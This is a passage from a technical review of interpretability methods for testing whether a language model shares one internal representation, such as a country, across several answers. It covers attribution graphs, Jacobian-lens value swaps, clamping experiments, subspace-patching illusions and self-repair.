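E is the average over many tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted toward tokens where the target is more active. For example, the virtual weight from the France feature might be 0.1 to a Paris feature and 0.5 to a knitting feature. If the France feature's weighted average activation is 3 for Paris but only 0.01 for knitting, the adjusted connections are 0.3 and 0.005, which moves the Paris feature from second place to first.

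This correction makes many more of the game feature's connections interpretable, but it can also rank a feature highly just because it tends to be active with the source. Some pairs had a tiny virtual weight but a large adjusted one. The correction also misses inhibition, because a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active at the same time.

Another approach is to keep only the features active on a narrow set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues did this with two-digit addition and could interpret most of the remaining connections. To study countries, a researcher could keep the features active on at least ten of several hundred questions about places.

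Both approaches are also limited because the virtual weight covers only the direct route at one token, while the France value usually has to move from "Marseille" to the end of the prompt through attention heads. A global list can suggest readers to look for, but it will miss connections that depend on attention heads moving the value between tokens.

### Readers that choose where attention looks

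Suppose a prompt lists emergency phone numbers for several countries, continues with the Marseille text, and asks which number the traveller should call. An attention head might use "France" to find the right entry and copy its number. The France value then determines the answer, but only through where the head attends. The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it shows the number moving from the list to the answer but not why the head attended to that entry.

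Ameisen and colleagues found the same gap in Haiku. When the model picks "B" in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer back to the letter B in the list but doesn't show how the model identified B as correct. They describe their graphs as essentially useless in many such cases. An intervention that freezes attention also misses these readers, so a test of fan-out should let attention patterns change, as Birardi and Paulo did.

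Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover attention. A head's attention score depends on the vector at the position that is looking, x_q, and the vector at the position it might look at, x_k:

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

W combines the head's query and key weights. If each vector is approximately a sum of features, the score splits into a term for each pair:

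score ≈ Σ a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W g_j)

Here a_i is the activation of feature i at the looking position, b_j is the activation of feature j at the other position, and f_i and g_j are the directions of those features. The remaining terms come from biases and from what the features don't capture. In the phone example, one large term might pair France at the end of the prompt with France in the list.

The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, to learn which heads' scores to examine. This would be hard with transcoders, because the number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They instead train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer. The disadvantage is that steps through MLPs are no longer linear, and an edge may hold only close to the prompt under study.

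In the extended graph for the multiple-choice question, "correct answer" features at "1945" attracted attention from the end of the prompt. The researchers could change the model's answer by suppressing these features at option B and adding them at another option. Another prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The important heads for this prompt matched features for the names of aunts and uncles. The researchers directly tested whether the heads read these features by removing them from the heads' input at "Sally" while leaving them available to the rest of the model. The model then predicted generic aunts' names instead.

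A third case shows the difference between a shared reader and a shared variable. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, it used one set of heads that attend when a property fits and another that attend when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Since they read a colour in one prompt and numbers in another, we can't infer from their reuse whether several computations share one colour representation.

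Kamath and colleagues still couldn't trace how the "correct answer" features arise, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. The method also explains individual attention scores better than the final attention pattern, because the attention each position receives depends on the scores of the others. A head may attend to France in the list partly because something lowered Japan's score, and researchers have to find such effects by hand.

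### Missing pieces and mismatches

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing backward stops there. One request to write malware was written in scrambled capital letters. Almost every node at the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

A graph's replacement score measures how much of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through features rather than errors. On the Dallas prompt in Gemma, the automatic groups scored 0.53 and the human groups 0.30, with features outside the groups counted as missing. If the graph for the language question scores much lower than the graph for the capital question, a weak France edge in the language graph is poor evidence that the language answer doesn't use France. A fan-out table should therefore give the score beside each column.

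The graph leaves out features that are off, even if the value under test suppresses them. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and things suppress features for being unable to answer. If the value France suppresses a feature, that effect is also part of its fan-out. The researcher can look for such effects by comparing texts about France with similar texts about an unknown country, and including features that are active in only one of the two.

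Leaving out questions whose graphs are unreadable may also make a representation look more widely shared than it is. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present come from that quarter.

Several experiments have measured how well graphs predict what happens in the original model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the graph's estimates. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings. They also disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. An edge to a nearby reader is therefore more trustworthy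 than a long chain of edges that ends in an answer.

Graph edges also seem to provide information beyond which features are active together. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied transcoders and graphs to image generators. In SD3.5-medium, editing features connected in the graph corrected a colour bias more often than editing features that were merely active together, and it ruined the pictured object less often. The graph-based edits still ruined about a third of the objects, so the selected features affected more than colour.

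The cross-layer design can also make the graph differ from the model. The training penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features that each write to one layer have a total of 4. If we ignore a further function that limits large penalties, training therefore favours computing something once and writing it to many layers. Suppose the original model first computes "France" from "Marseille", then uses it to retrieve both Paris and the French language. An early "Marseille" feature could still learn to write information about both directly into later layers, and the graph would then show separate rules instead of the shared "France" state.

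Something similar may have happened in an example from Ameisen and colleagues. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. Using a cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with a few early Copenhagen features. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out the mutual reinforcement, which may be part of the original computation. Comparing both types of graph is a sensible check, although Shi and colleagues note that a transcoder's usefulness depends on how well it approximates the model.

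A cross-layer feature can also make private copies look like one source. Its output vectors at different layers can point in different directions, and each outgoing edge sums their effects. Suppose the original model writes France along one direction in layer 5 and another in layer 12. Only the capital reader uses the first direction, and only the language reader uses the second. A cross-layer transcoder could represent both with a single France feature that has edges to both readers. To check, a researcher can compare the feature's output vectors and change its contribution at one layer at a time. If the change at layer 5 affects only the capital and the change at layer 12 affects only the language, the node stands for two representations.

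## Swapping the value once and checking every answer

An attribution graph suggests which components might read a value. To test whether several answers depend on that value, a researcher can replace it and see which answers change. The edit has to be the same for every question. If the researcher tunes the direction or layer separately for the capital and language questions, the edits can change two separate copies of the value, one used for each answer, and the result will look like a single shared variable.

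### The procedure

1. Choose pairs of values, such as France and China, and questions that the model already answers correctly for both.
2. Fix the directions, layers, token positions and strength of the swap on material that stays out of the test.
3. Make the same swap under every question, let the network run on, and record its top answer and the scores of the old and new answers.
4. Count a success only if the top answer is the one that the new value implies. After a swap from France to China, "Beijing" counts and "Tokyo" doesn't. The answers to control questions should stay the same.
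5. Report the success rate for each question as well as the average.

The average can hide differences between questions. A rate of 50% over four questions could mean that each answer changes half the time, as we might expect from a weak edit to a shared value. It could also mean that two answers always change and two never do, in which case the network probably doesn't use the value to answer those last two questions.

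Recording which answers change together also helps. If each of the four answers changes on half of the swaps and the failures are independent, all four change on only (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, of the swaps. If each swap works for every question or for none, all four change on 50%. The second pattern suggests a common cause, although an edit that covers several private copies of the value could also produce it.

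### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic provide the most detailed example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They describe their work as a search for something like the shared workspace that one theory of consciousness attributes to the brain, but their experiments are evidence about whether computations share a variable, whether or not that comparison holds.

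Their swap needs a direction for each value that doesn't depend on the test questions. They get it from the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in the residual stream affects what the model goes on to write. For each layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the stream after the last layer at the same token or a later one. The average E covers many pairs of tokens in 1,000 text prompts. W_U is the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores, and the row of W_U J_ℓ for a token w is that token's lens vector, v_w. The dot product of v_w with a small change in the stream at layer ℓ estimates how much the change raises the score of w at the same position or a later one.

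The lens also works for reading. Passing J_ℓ h through the model's usual output step ranks the whole vocabulary, and a high rank for "France" suggests that the model is disposed to say "France" at some point. Averaging over many texts matters because the derivatives from a single prompt would mix this general disposition with how that prompt uses the country.

To swap a source s for a target t, the researchers put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix V = [v_s v_t] and compute

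c = V†h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V† is the pseudoinverse of V, so c holds the amounts of the two vectors that together best match h. The function σ exchanges the two amounts. For example, if h contains 4 units of the France vector and 1 of the China vector, the swap subtracts 3 units of France and adds 3 of China. The part of h at right angles to both vectors stays the same. At double strength, the swap subtracts and adds 6 units, leaving −2 of France and 7 of China. A text about China might never produce such amounts, so a success at double strength is weaker evidence about what the model normally does.

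The lens is an approximation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the activations followed a Gaussian distribution, J_ℓ would be the slope of the best linear prediction of the average future output. Real activations aren't Gaussian and the later layers aren't linear, and in Qwen3-8B the errors from both were largest in early layers. A small share of token pairs accounted for most of the sensitivity. Building the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects made it better at revealing intermediate concepts.

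The lens also has vectors only for single tokens. "Tchaikovsky" spans several tokens, and swapping the vectors for the first pieces of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" didn't change the model's answer about the composer's nationality. Gurnee and colleagues then built a vector for each full name from passages in which it was the natural next word. Swapping these vectors changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". So a swap may fail only because the lens missed the representation.

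### Four questions about a named country

For their main test of fan-out, Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". For each prompt, they replaced France with China in the same band of middle layers at every token. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then gave China's capital, language and continent.

The full test had sixteen question templates, four each for countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four values, giving twelve ordered pairs per template and 16 × 12 = 192 trials in total. The answer implied by the new value ranked first in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the swap was made at double strength.

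The success rate averaged 40% but differed greatly between categories. At normal strength, the swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for number words. It succeeded in 34 of 96 trials for months and animals combined, more often for months. The six failures for countries involved at most six of the twelve country pairs, so all four answers changed in at least six pairs.

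When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, though the new one had often moved up the ranking. Failures were most common where the original value's lens vector had little similarity to the stream before the edit, which makes sense because exchanging two small amounts hardly changes the stream. The result for number words could mean that the model handles small numbers outside the lens directions, or that it represents them along directions that those words' lens vectors don't match.

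An important limitation of the country test is that the prompt names the country. The swap is more selective than replacing the word "France", because it changes the vector only along two lens directions in the middle layers. Its success shows that these four answers depend on the country information along those directions, but not that the model inferred a value and then shared it.

### Values the model has to infer

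Other experiments used prompts that never state the value, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model completes with "8". Replacing the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to "6". Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 two-step factual prompts, replacing each intermediate value with a random one from the same category. The answer matching the new value ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Each prompt asks only one question, so these rates measure whether the model uses the inferred value, not how many computations share it.

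The swap could also work by changing the answer directly. Suppose the lens vectors for capitals have a simple structure, with k standing for "capital":

v_Paris = v_France + k

v_Beijing = v_China + k

Then v_Beijing − v_Paris = v_China − v_France, so adding v_China and subtracting v_France is the same edit as adding v_Beijing and subtracting v_Paris. This edit would change the answer even if no later component looked up a capital.

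To test this, the researchers swapped the intermediate values and the answers separately, over different ranges of layers. Swapping the intermediate value took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17 percent, whereas equivalent edits should have worked at the same depths. This is good evidence that Claude uses the intermediate value before it has computed the answer. However, the researchers made this comparison for the two-step prompts, not for the sixteen templates.

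An arithmetic prompt gives clearer evidence that later steps operate on the swapped value. Sonnet 4.5 correctly answers 49 to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which has the intermediate values 21 and 42. When the researchers replaced 21 with 63, the model's top answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. When they replaced 42 with 63, the top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7, because only the addition remained. These results also show that lens vectors can capture some numbers the model uses, despite the failures with number words.

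A swap can also change more than one part of a single output. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping the lens vector for "fight" with the one for "light" at every token changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it.

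The researchers then tested how much of an inferred value's effect comes from the lens directions. For each of 90 two-step prompts, they averaged the model's activations over other prompts that implied the same intermediate value through different clues and asked different questions about it. They subtracted the average over all intermediate values, then split the resulting vector into a combination of 25 lens vectors, which typically explained 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder.

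| What the researchers swapped | New answer came top |
|---|---|
| The single lens vector for the value | 60% |
| The part made of lens vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part clamped | 6% |

Clamping means holding the lens part at its normal value in later layers, so that the model can't rewrite it to match the edited remainder. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder works mostly by changing the lens part in those layers. But a later component that adds up signals from both parts would still receive some "France" from the clamped lens part along with "China" from the remainder, so the 6% may understate how much later components read the remainder.

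### Tasks that ignore the swap

The passage-language experiment mentioned earlier covers a wider range of tasks. For each of the eight passages, the model had to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or decide whether the passage switches language partway through. Each time, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the language's lens vector at the question's tokens. These are the results for a Spanish passage and a swap from Spanish to French.

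| Task | Normal output | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch languages? | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. If the model was comparing each sentence with one record of the passage's language, swapping that record to French should have stopped the French sentence from standing out.

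The same split appeared across all eight passages. The named language and the answers that depend on it changed with the swap on essentially every trial, while the continuations and the detection of a foreign sentence hardly changed. Averaging the six rows in the table would give 67%, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a slightly unreliable edit to a shared variable.

The four rows whose answers change to match the swap are good evidence of sharing, because the answers are all different words and only one of them names the language. But all four answers are facts that someone could look up from the name of a language, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of computation.

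It is harder to tell why the swap did not affect the other two tasks. The model could still have read "Spanish" from the unedited passage, perhaps along the same lens direction. It may also have detected the French sentence while reading the passage, before it reached the edited tokens. In the continuation task, each new Spanish word is further evidence that the text is in Spanish. Repeating the swap at the passage's tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

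The line-length experiment rules out some of them, because its swap covered every token. The model read a short passage broken into lines and had to continue it with similar line breaks, give the length of a line in characters, or give the first letter of that number. The researchers swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties.

In one example, the swap changed the reported length from 46 to 65 and the first letter from "F" to "S", but the model still broke its line in the same place. Across eleven passages, the answers to the two questions reliably changed with the swap, but the line breaks didn't.

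The swap should have produced exactly 66, so 65 is a success only if any number in the sixties counts. The first-letter question avoids this problem because every number in the sixties begins with "S", but for the same reason it can't detect small errors.

The lens could read the name of the language about equally well in every task, but in the line-length experiment it found almost no counts while the model was only continuing the text. In the example, counts appeared at 20 token positions when the question asked for the length, and at even more when it asked for the first letter.

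The model must have some information about line length to break lines in the right place. It presumably keeps this in another form, which the line-breaking computation reads, and produces a lens-readable count only when a question requires one. The researchers edited only that count. If the model derives the count from the representation it uses to break lines, editing that representation would change the results of all three tasks.

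Both experiments therefore show only partial sharing. Several answers depend on one representation, but other behaviour that needs the same information doesn't depend on it, at least where the researchers made the edit. This fits what Ma and colleagues call a mixture. The line count also fails their stricter condition for sharing, which requires the network to form the representation in the same way whatever the question.

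Gurnee and colleagues found a similar separation without a swap. They showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" became much more prominent in the lens, but a probe for real Python code, with its lens part removed, barely responded. The same probe responded strongly to real Python code. This pattern also held for verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, with 24 examples of each. However, "the code is Python" and "I have been asked to imagine Python" are different facts, so the two measurements may track two variables instead of two representations of the same variable.

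The computations that depend on a lens vector can also vary by layer. In 63 examples, a sentence implied something without naming it, such as France through a trip with croissants and the Louvre. The model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the France vector from the earlier middle layers left the naming task largely intact, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. Removing the vector from later layers made "France" less likely in both tasks. A swap at one layer can therefore miss computations that a swap at another layer would affect.

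The division between tasks probably extends beyond these examples. The researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero at the heaviest setting. Multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text were almost unaffected. This suggests that the model can do many tasks without the lens vectors, but removing ten at once can't show which tasks share a particular value.

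### Evidence from the weights

If many components read the lens vectors, the model's weights should respond to them strongly. Gurnee and colleagues fed individual directions into the next MLP layer and measured the size of its output. In the middle layers, the output was up to about ten times as large for lens vectors as for random directions. The directions that single neurons write produced outputs about as large as random directions did.

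They also looked for attention heads that relay lens vectors between tokens. A head scored well if it passed the vectors on strongly and kept different ones distinguishable. The top 1% of heads in the middle layers scored much better on lens vectors than the best heads for any comparison set that wasn't aligned with the lens. One of these sets applied the same random rotation to all the lens vectors, which preserves their arrangement relative to each other, so that arrangement alone doesn't explain the result.

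After the researchers switched those heads off, only 67% of the lens's 25 highest-ranked words stayed in the top 25 in the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% after they switched off random heads from the same layers. But the model's next-word prediction changed at just 5% of positions, against 2% for the random heads. The researchers also added a concept's lens vector while the model read the user's message, then asked whether it had noticed an implanted thought. Switching off the relaying heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%.

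These results show that the model is well suited to distributing lens vectors, but they don't show that many components read any particular value. The MLP measurement also uses each direction alone, although the rest of the residual stream can determine whether a neuron is active.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long raise two further objections in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of invited responses. First, the lens selects vectors by their effect on later output, so we should expect them to be unusually influential even if each works through a different mechanism. The swap experiments are better evidence on this point than the weights, because they test whether the answers change in the specific way we would predict from the new value. Second, the scores for the relaying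 heads are averages, so a head could score well by relaying only some of the vectors, or by relaying them imperfectly. Comparing heads by how well they relay each individual vector would address this objection.

### Results from other models

Nanda and two collaborators repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. They built their lens from only 25 prompts, which is probably enough, since ten worked almost as well as 1,000 in Anthropic's comparisons. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that their results were mixed.

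When the model silently chose an item from a category, swapping that item had a weak but positive effect on the item it named. The lens had moderate success finding concepts that the model had been told to keep in mind. Reading and swapping both worked in experiments with intermediate concepts in other languages and with misspelled words. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda suggests that errors in the replication or the model's weaker abilities could explain this.

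The two-step factual questions are the most relevant to sharing. Swapping the intermediate value changed Qwen's answers somewhat, but swapping the answer itself consistently worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors have the simple relation described above. If so, the France swap may have worked only because it was partly a Paris swap. In Claude, the earlier effect of intermediate swaps is evidence against this explanation, but the Qwen results show that a successful intermediate swap isn't enough evidence without comparing it to an answer swap.

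The replications that Nanda lists don't include the sixteen question templates or the passage-language experiment, so the main evidence for fan-out and its limits still comes from Anthropic's tests on its own models.

Some related evidence comes from models that process images. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) built one lens for the part of the model that processes the image and another for the part that produces text. Both lenses translate internal activity into the same vocabulary. For the second lens, Huang and Wang gave image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight in the average, because images contain far more tokens than questions do.

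Huang and Wang then replaced concepts inside the models and asked questions about the images. Replacing a concept could redirect answers that required several steps of reasoning, and could affect several aspects of the reasoning that followed. Huang and Wang found effects across tasks in models of different sizes from several families. This design avoids one weakness of the France test, because a model can get the concept from the picture without the prompt naming it.

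The effects were generally stronger when Huang and Wang represented a concept by a larger set of tokens instead of its name alone. A larger set may capture more of the concept, but it can also include parts of the answers. If the set for "bicycle" contained "pedals", for example, swapping the set could change the answer to a question about how the object moves, even if the model never used "bicycle" to work it out. Swapping a larger set could also change several private copies at once, so it helps to report results for both the single name and the full set.

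## Telling one representation from copies and correlates

When one swap changes several answers, the answers may all depend on one representation. The swap may instead have changed several copies at once, or a correlate, which is a different variable that agreed with the intended one in every test prompt. To tell these cases apart, a researcher looks for an intervention that changes some of the answers and leaves the rest unchanged.

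### Fit on one question, then look for an exception

Suppose a researcher uses distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction that changes the answer about the capital from "Paris" to "Beijing". The researcher then makes the same swap under questions about the language and the currency, and repeats the test, fitting the direction on each of the other questions in turn. The success rates below are invented.

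| Direction fitted on | Capital | Language | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 80% | 8% | 76% |
| Language | 6% | 74% | 9% |
| Currency | 78% | 5% | 81% |

Here the capital and currency answers seem to share a representation, while the language answer has its own. If instead the direction fitted on the capital also changed the language answer, but the direction fitted on the language did not change the capital answer, the language answer might depend on a copy that the network makes from the representation used for the capital answer.

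High rates everywhere are harder to interpret, because the fitted direction may bundle several copies together, as in network B. The next step is to try to break the bundle by training a new direction to change one answer and keep the others:

loss = −log p("Beijing" | capital question) − λ Σ log p(original answer | other question)

The sum covers all the other questions, and λ sets the weight on leaving them unaffected. The researcher tests the result on countries and phrasings not used in training.

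If the search succeeds, the capital answer depends on something that the language answer doesn't. This could be a private copy of the country or the word "Paris", which the model has already looked up. To help distinguish the two, researchers can compare the layers where the edit works with those where directly swapping "Paris" for "Beijing" works.

A search may fail to find an edit that changes the model's answer about the capital without changing its answer about the language, even if the two answers rely on separate representations. The representations may overlap so much that no edit can change one alone, or the search may be too weak. A sensible control is to run the same search on two variables that must be separate, such as the country where Ana grew up and the country she is visiting. If the search can't change one of those without changing the other, its failure to separate the capital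 from the language is weak evidence of sharing.

### Hold one representation and swap the other

When researchers suspect that a specific representation is a copy, clamping gives a more direct test. For example, they can swap the original representation of France while clamping the suspected copy at its normal value, or the reverse. On Claude, clamping cut the effect of one swap from 28% to 6%.

| Arrangement | Swap P, leave Q free | Swap P, hold Q | Swap Q, hold P |
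|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers read P, and nothing reads Q | Both change | Both change | Neither changes |
| P writes Q, and both answers read Q | Both change | Neither changes | Both change |
| P writes Q; the capital reads P and the language reads Q | Both change | Capital changes | Language changes |
| P and Q have separate writers; the capital reads P and the language reads Q | Capital changes | Capital changes | Language changes |
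| Both answers read the sum of P and Q | Both weaken, and may not change | Both weaken, and may not change | Both weaken, and may not change |

The third arrangement is the easiest to miss because an ordinary swap of P changes both answers. The researcher can detect that the language answer has its own copy only by using the clamp. In the last arrangement, P and Q are two parts of one distributed representation, so the researcher also has to swap them together.

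In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) describe an extreme example of information spread across token positions. They gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of a task, such as writing words in capitals, followed by a new word. A probe could identify the task perfectly from the activation at the last example, but replacing that activation with one from another task never made the model switch tasks, whichever of the 28 layers they edited. Replacing the layer 8 activations at every token of the examples switched the model from repeating words to capitalising them in 96% of 50 trials. Editing one to three output positions had no effect, and editing ten worked 10% of the time.

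Someone who tested one position at a time would have concluded that nothing used the task information there. The new word's position probably combines information from all the examples, so the signals at the separate positions look more like redundant parts of one representation than private copies. The 96% is also a best case, since only 7 of the 56 ordered pairs of tasks reached 50% and the average was 16.7%.

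### Trace what writes each one

Clamping can show that different components read two representations, P and Q, but the same component may still write both. To check, the researcher uses path patching with P as the receiver, and then with Q.

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested whether the writer can be predicted from which source of information would be more useful to the network. The experiments used small networks that learn to predict a simulated environment. The networks could read one fixed property of the environment directly from single frames, or infer it from how the environment responded to actions over time. Each route could supply the property when it was the only one available in training.

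Vakalis measured how much the training loss would rise without each route, and chose two settings that differed in which route's removal would raise it more. Before training the network, Vakalis predicted that it would get the property from that route in each setting. To identify the route in use, Vakalis replaced one stream of information at a time with the stream from another episode and checked whether a probe could still recover the property.

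Contrary to the prediction, the networks used the direct route in both settings, even where the temporal route had an advantage of about 51 standard errors. When Vakalis trained without the direct route in that setting, the probe recovered the property from the temporal route with an R² of 0.90, so the network had been able to use that route.

The outcome can also vary between training runs. Vakalis trained twenty networks with the same design, data and schedule, at a setting where the temporal route was just becoming detectable. The temporal signal crossed the probe's threshold in nine of them. In a related experiment with a recurrent network, the signal stayed below the threshold but still improved predictions slightly.

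These networks are much simpler than language models, and the experiments concern where a value comes from, not how many computations read it. Still, the experiments give good reason to test the routes instead of inferring them from the training objective. They also suggest that a finding about copies in one network may not hold for another trained the same way.

### Use inputs on which the candidates disagree

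Whether a city is in France correlates with many other variables. In a test set of French and Chinese cities, "the country is France" always agrees with "people here speak French" and "this place is in Europe", so a direction fitted to those cities could represent any of the three. Adding Geneva and Dakar helps, because French is widely used in both but neither is in France. Pairs such as Geneva and Zurich also help, because the country stays the same and the main language changes. If activations along the direction are similar for Geneva and Marseille but differ between Geneva and Zurich, the direction probably represents the language.

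The swap should then use the same inputs. After the value from the Geneva text is inserted into the Marseille text, a question about the capital should produce "Bern" if the direction carries the country, but still "Paris" if it carries only the language.

To detect copies, a researcher can use inputs that lead the components writing them to produce different values. Given a text about a café in Hanoi that serves croissants, a component that relies on food might produce France, while one that relies on place names produces Vietnam. If the model's answer about the capital matches one country and its answer about the cuisine matches the other, the two answers probably have separate sources. But the model could also be treating the café's cuisine as a separate fact from the country, so the researcher has to choose questions that depend on the same variable.

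Cheng and Zhang tested whether the example tokens carry the operation, such as capitalising, or only the format of the output. When two tasks used the same operation but one added a full stop, replacing the tokens' activations never transferred the other format. When two sentiment tasks differed only in their labels, such as "positive" and "good", transfer succeeded 95% to 100% of the time. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the tokens carry templates for the output. That explains why incompatible tasks don't transfer, but if the tokens carried the full template, replacing their activations might be expected to remove the full stop. The design separates operation from format, but the results don't quite settle which one the activations carry.

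### Backups that start work after damage

Deleting a representation is a common way to look for copies. If the network still gives the same answer, something else seems to have supplied it, though that source may have been inactive until the deletion.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in language models recalling facts. When researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer's effect increased and partly made up for the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary training text instead of a narrow task. Later components usually restored only part of the lost effect, but the amount varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss.

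Some of this repair depends little on a spare copy. Before the final output step, the network divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output can make the stream smaller, so everything else is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less after that output is removed.

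Suppose a head that reads the France representation normally adds 4 to the score of "Paris" and a backup head adds nothing. After the researcher deletes the representation, the first head adds nothing and the backup adds 3. A researcher who compared only the final scores would see a drop of 1 and might conclude that the answer hardly depends on this representation. A genuine second source would also have added to the score before the deletion.

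The researcher should therefore measure each suspected component's contribution in the unedited run. Swapping is also safer than deleting, because the first head now writes a strong signal for "Beijing", so a backup that responds to a missing signal is less likely to activate. A backup could still respond to the conflict between the new value and the rest of the text. Freezing the later components at their normal activations shows how much of the effect depends on how they respond to the swap.

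### Swaps that open an inactive pathway

Searching for a selective edit carries the opposite risk of finding a copy the network never uses. The toy example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* had this problem, because its direction combined a part that never affects the output with a part that is normally inactive.

In the same paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda found a real case in GPT-2 small. When the model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, it represents whether the right name came first or second. They used DAS to find a direction for this position in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and they also searched the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed, on average. At 100% the preference disappears, and above that it reverses.

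| Where they made the swap | Whole activation | Learned direction | Direction without its ineffective part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, the learned direction removed nearly half of the preference, although replacing the entire activation slightly strengthened the preference. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's output ignores eliminated most of the direction's effect. Such a part can exist because the layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, so it is a much better candidate for the representation of position that the model uses.

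Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how part of an activation can have more effect than the whole. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation. If one part exceeds the whole, the rest must push the output back. Suppose the input changes an activation by Δ = (1, 0) and the output's gradient is w = (0, 1). The whole change has an effect of w · Δ = 0. But the direction halfway between them, d = (1, 1)/√2, gives

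(w · d)(d · Δ) = (1/√2)(1/√2) = ½

and the direction perpendicular to d gives −½. Neither effect occurs when the activation changes as it normally would. By the same rule, the rest of the MLP activation in GPT-2 should contribute roughly −8 − 46.7 = −54.7%, though the approximation may be poor for such a large change.

Researchers dispute whether to call this an illusion. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that a 2024 reply by Wu and colleagues rejects the dormant-pathway account. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that in their toy network, the labels "illusory" and "faithful" depend on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the hidden layer can give the supposedly illusory direction the role of the faithful one. They think this matters less in a real model, where the rotation would have to mix activations from different components. They also consider whether the MLP layer contains two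 real signals that cancel, but find this implausible because it would have to be true of almost every MLP layer between two communicating components.

Comparing the learned direction with the whole activation is a useful test for copies however this dispute is resolved. The researcher can also check how much the activation varies along the effective part of the direction across ordinary texts about different countries.

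### Split features and similar directions

A dictionary can split one variable into several narrow features, such as one France feature for travel writing and another for food writing. This is called feature splitting, and the resulting features can look like copies of the variable.

Researchers can distinguish splitting from private copies by testing every feature on every question in several kinds of text. A split feature should change all the answers, but only in contexts where it is active, whereas a private copy should change only some of the answers, in every context. Testing only the capital in travel texts and only the language in food texts would give the same result for splitting and private copies.

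Ma and colleagues compared sparse features with a learned code for the model's state by transplanting each from one text into another. The code scored about 80 and sparse features about 62. Sparse features also changed roughly 11% to 12% of the answers that should have stayed the same, compared with 4% for the code. The researchers suggest that single features may be too local or too numerous to capture what several computations use. However, the comparison favours the code because they had trained it to predict answers to many questions.

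Similar directions can mislead in the other way. Suppose two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.97:

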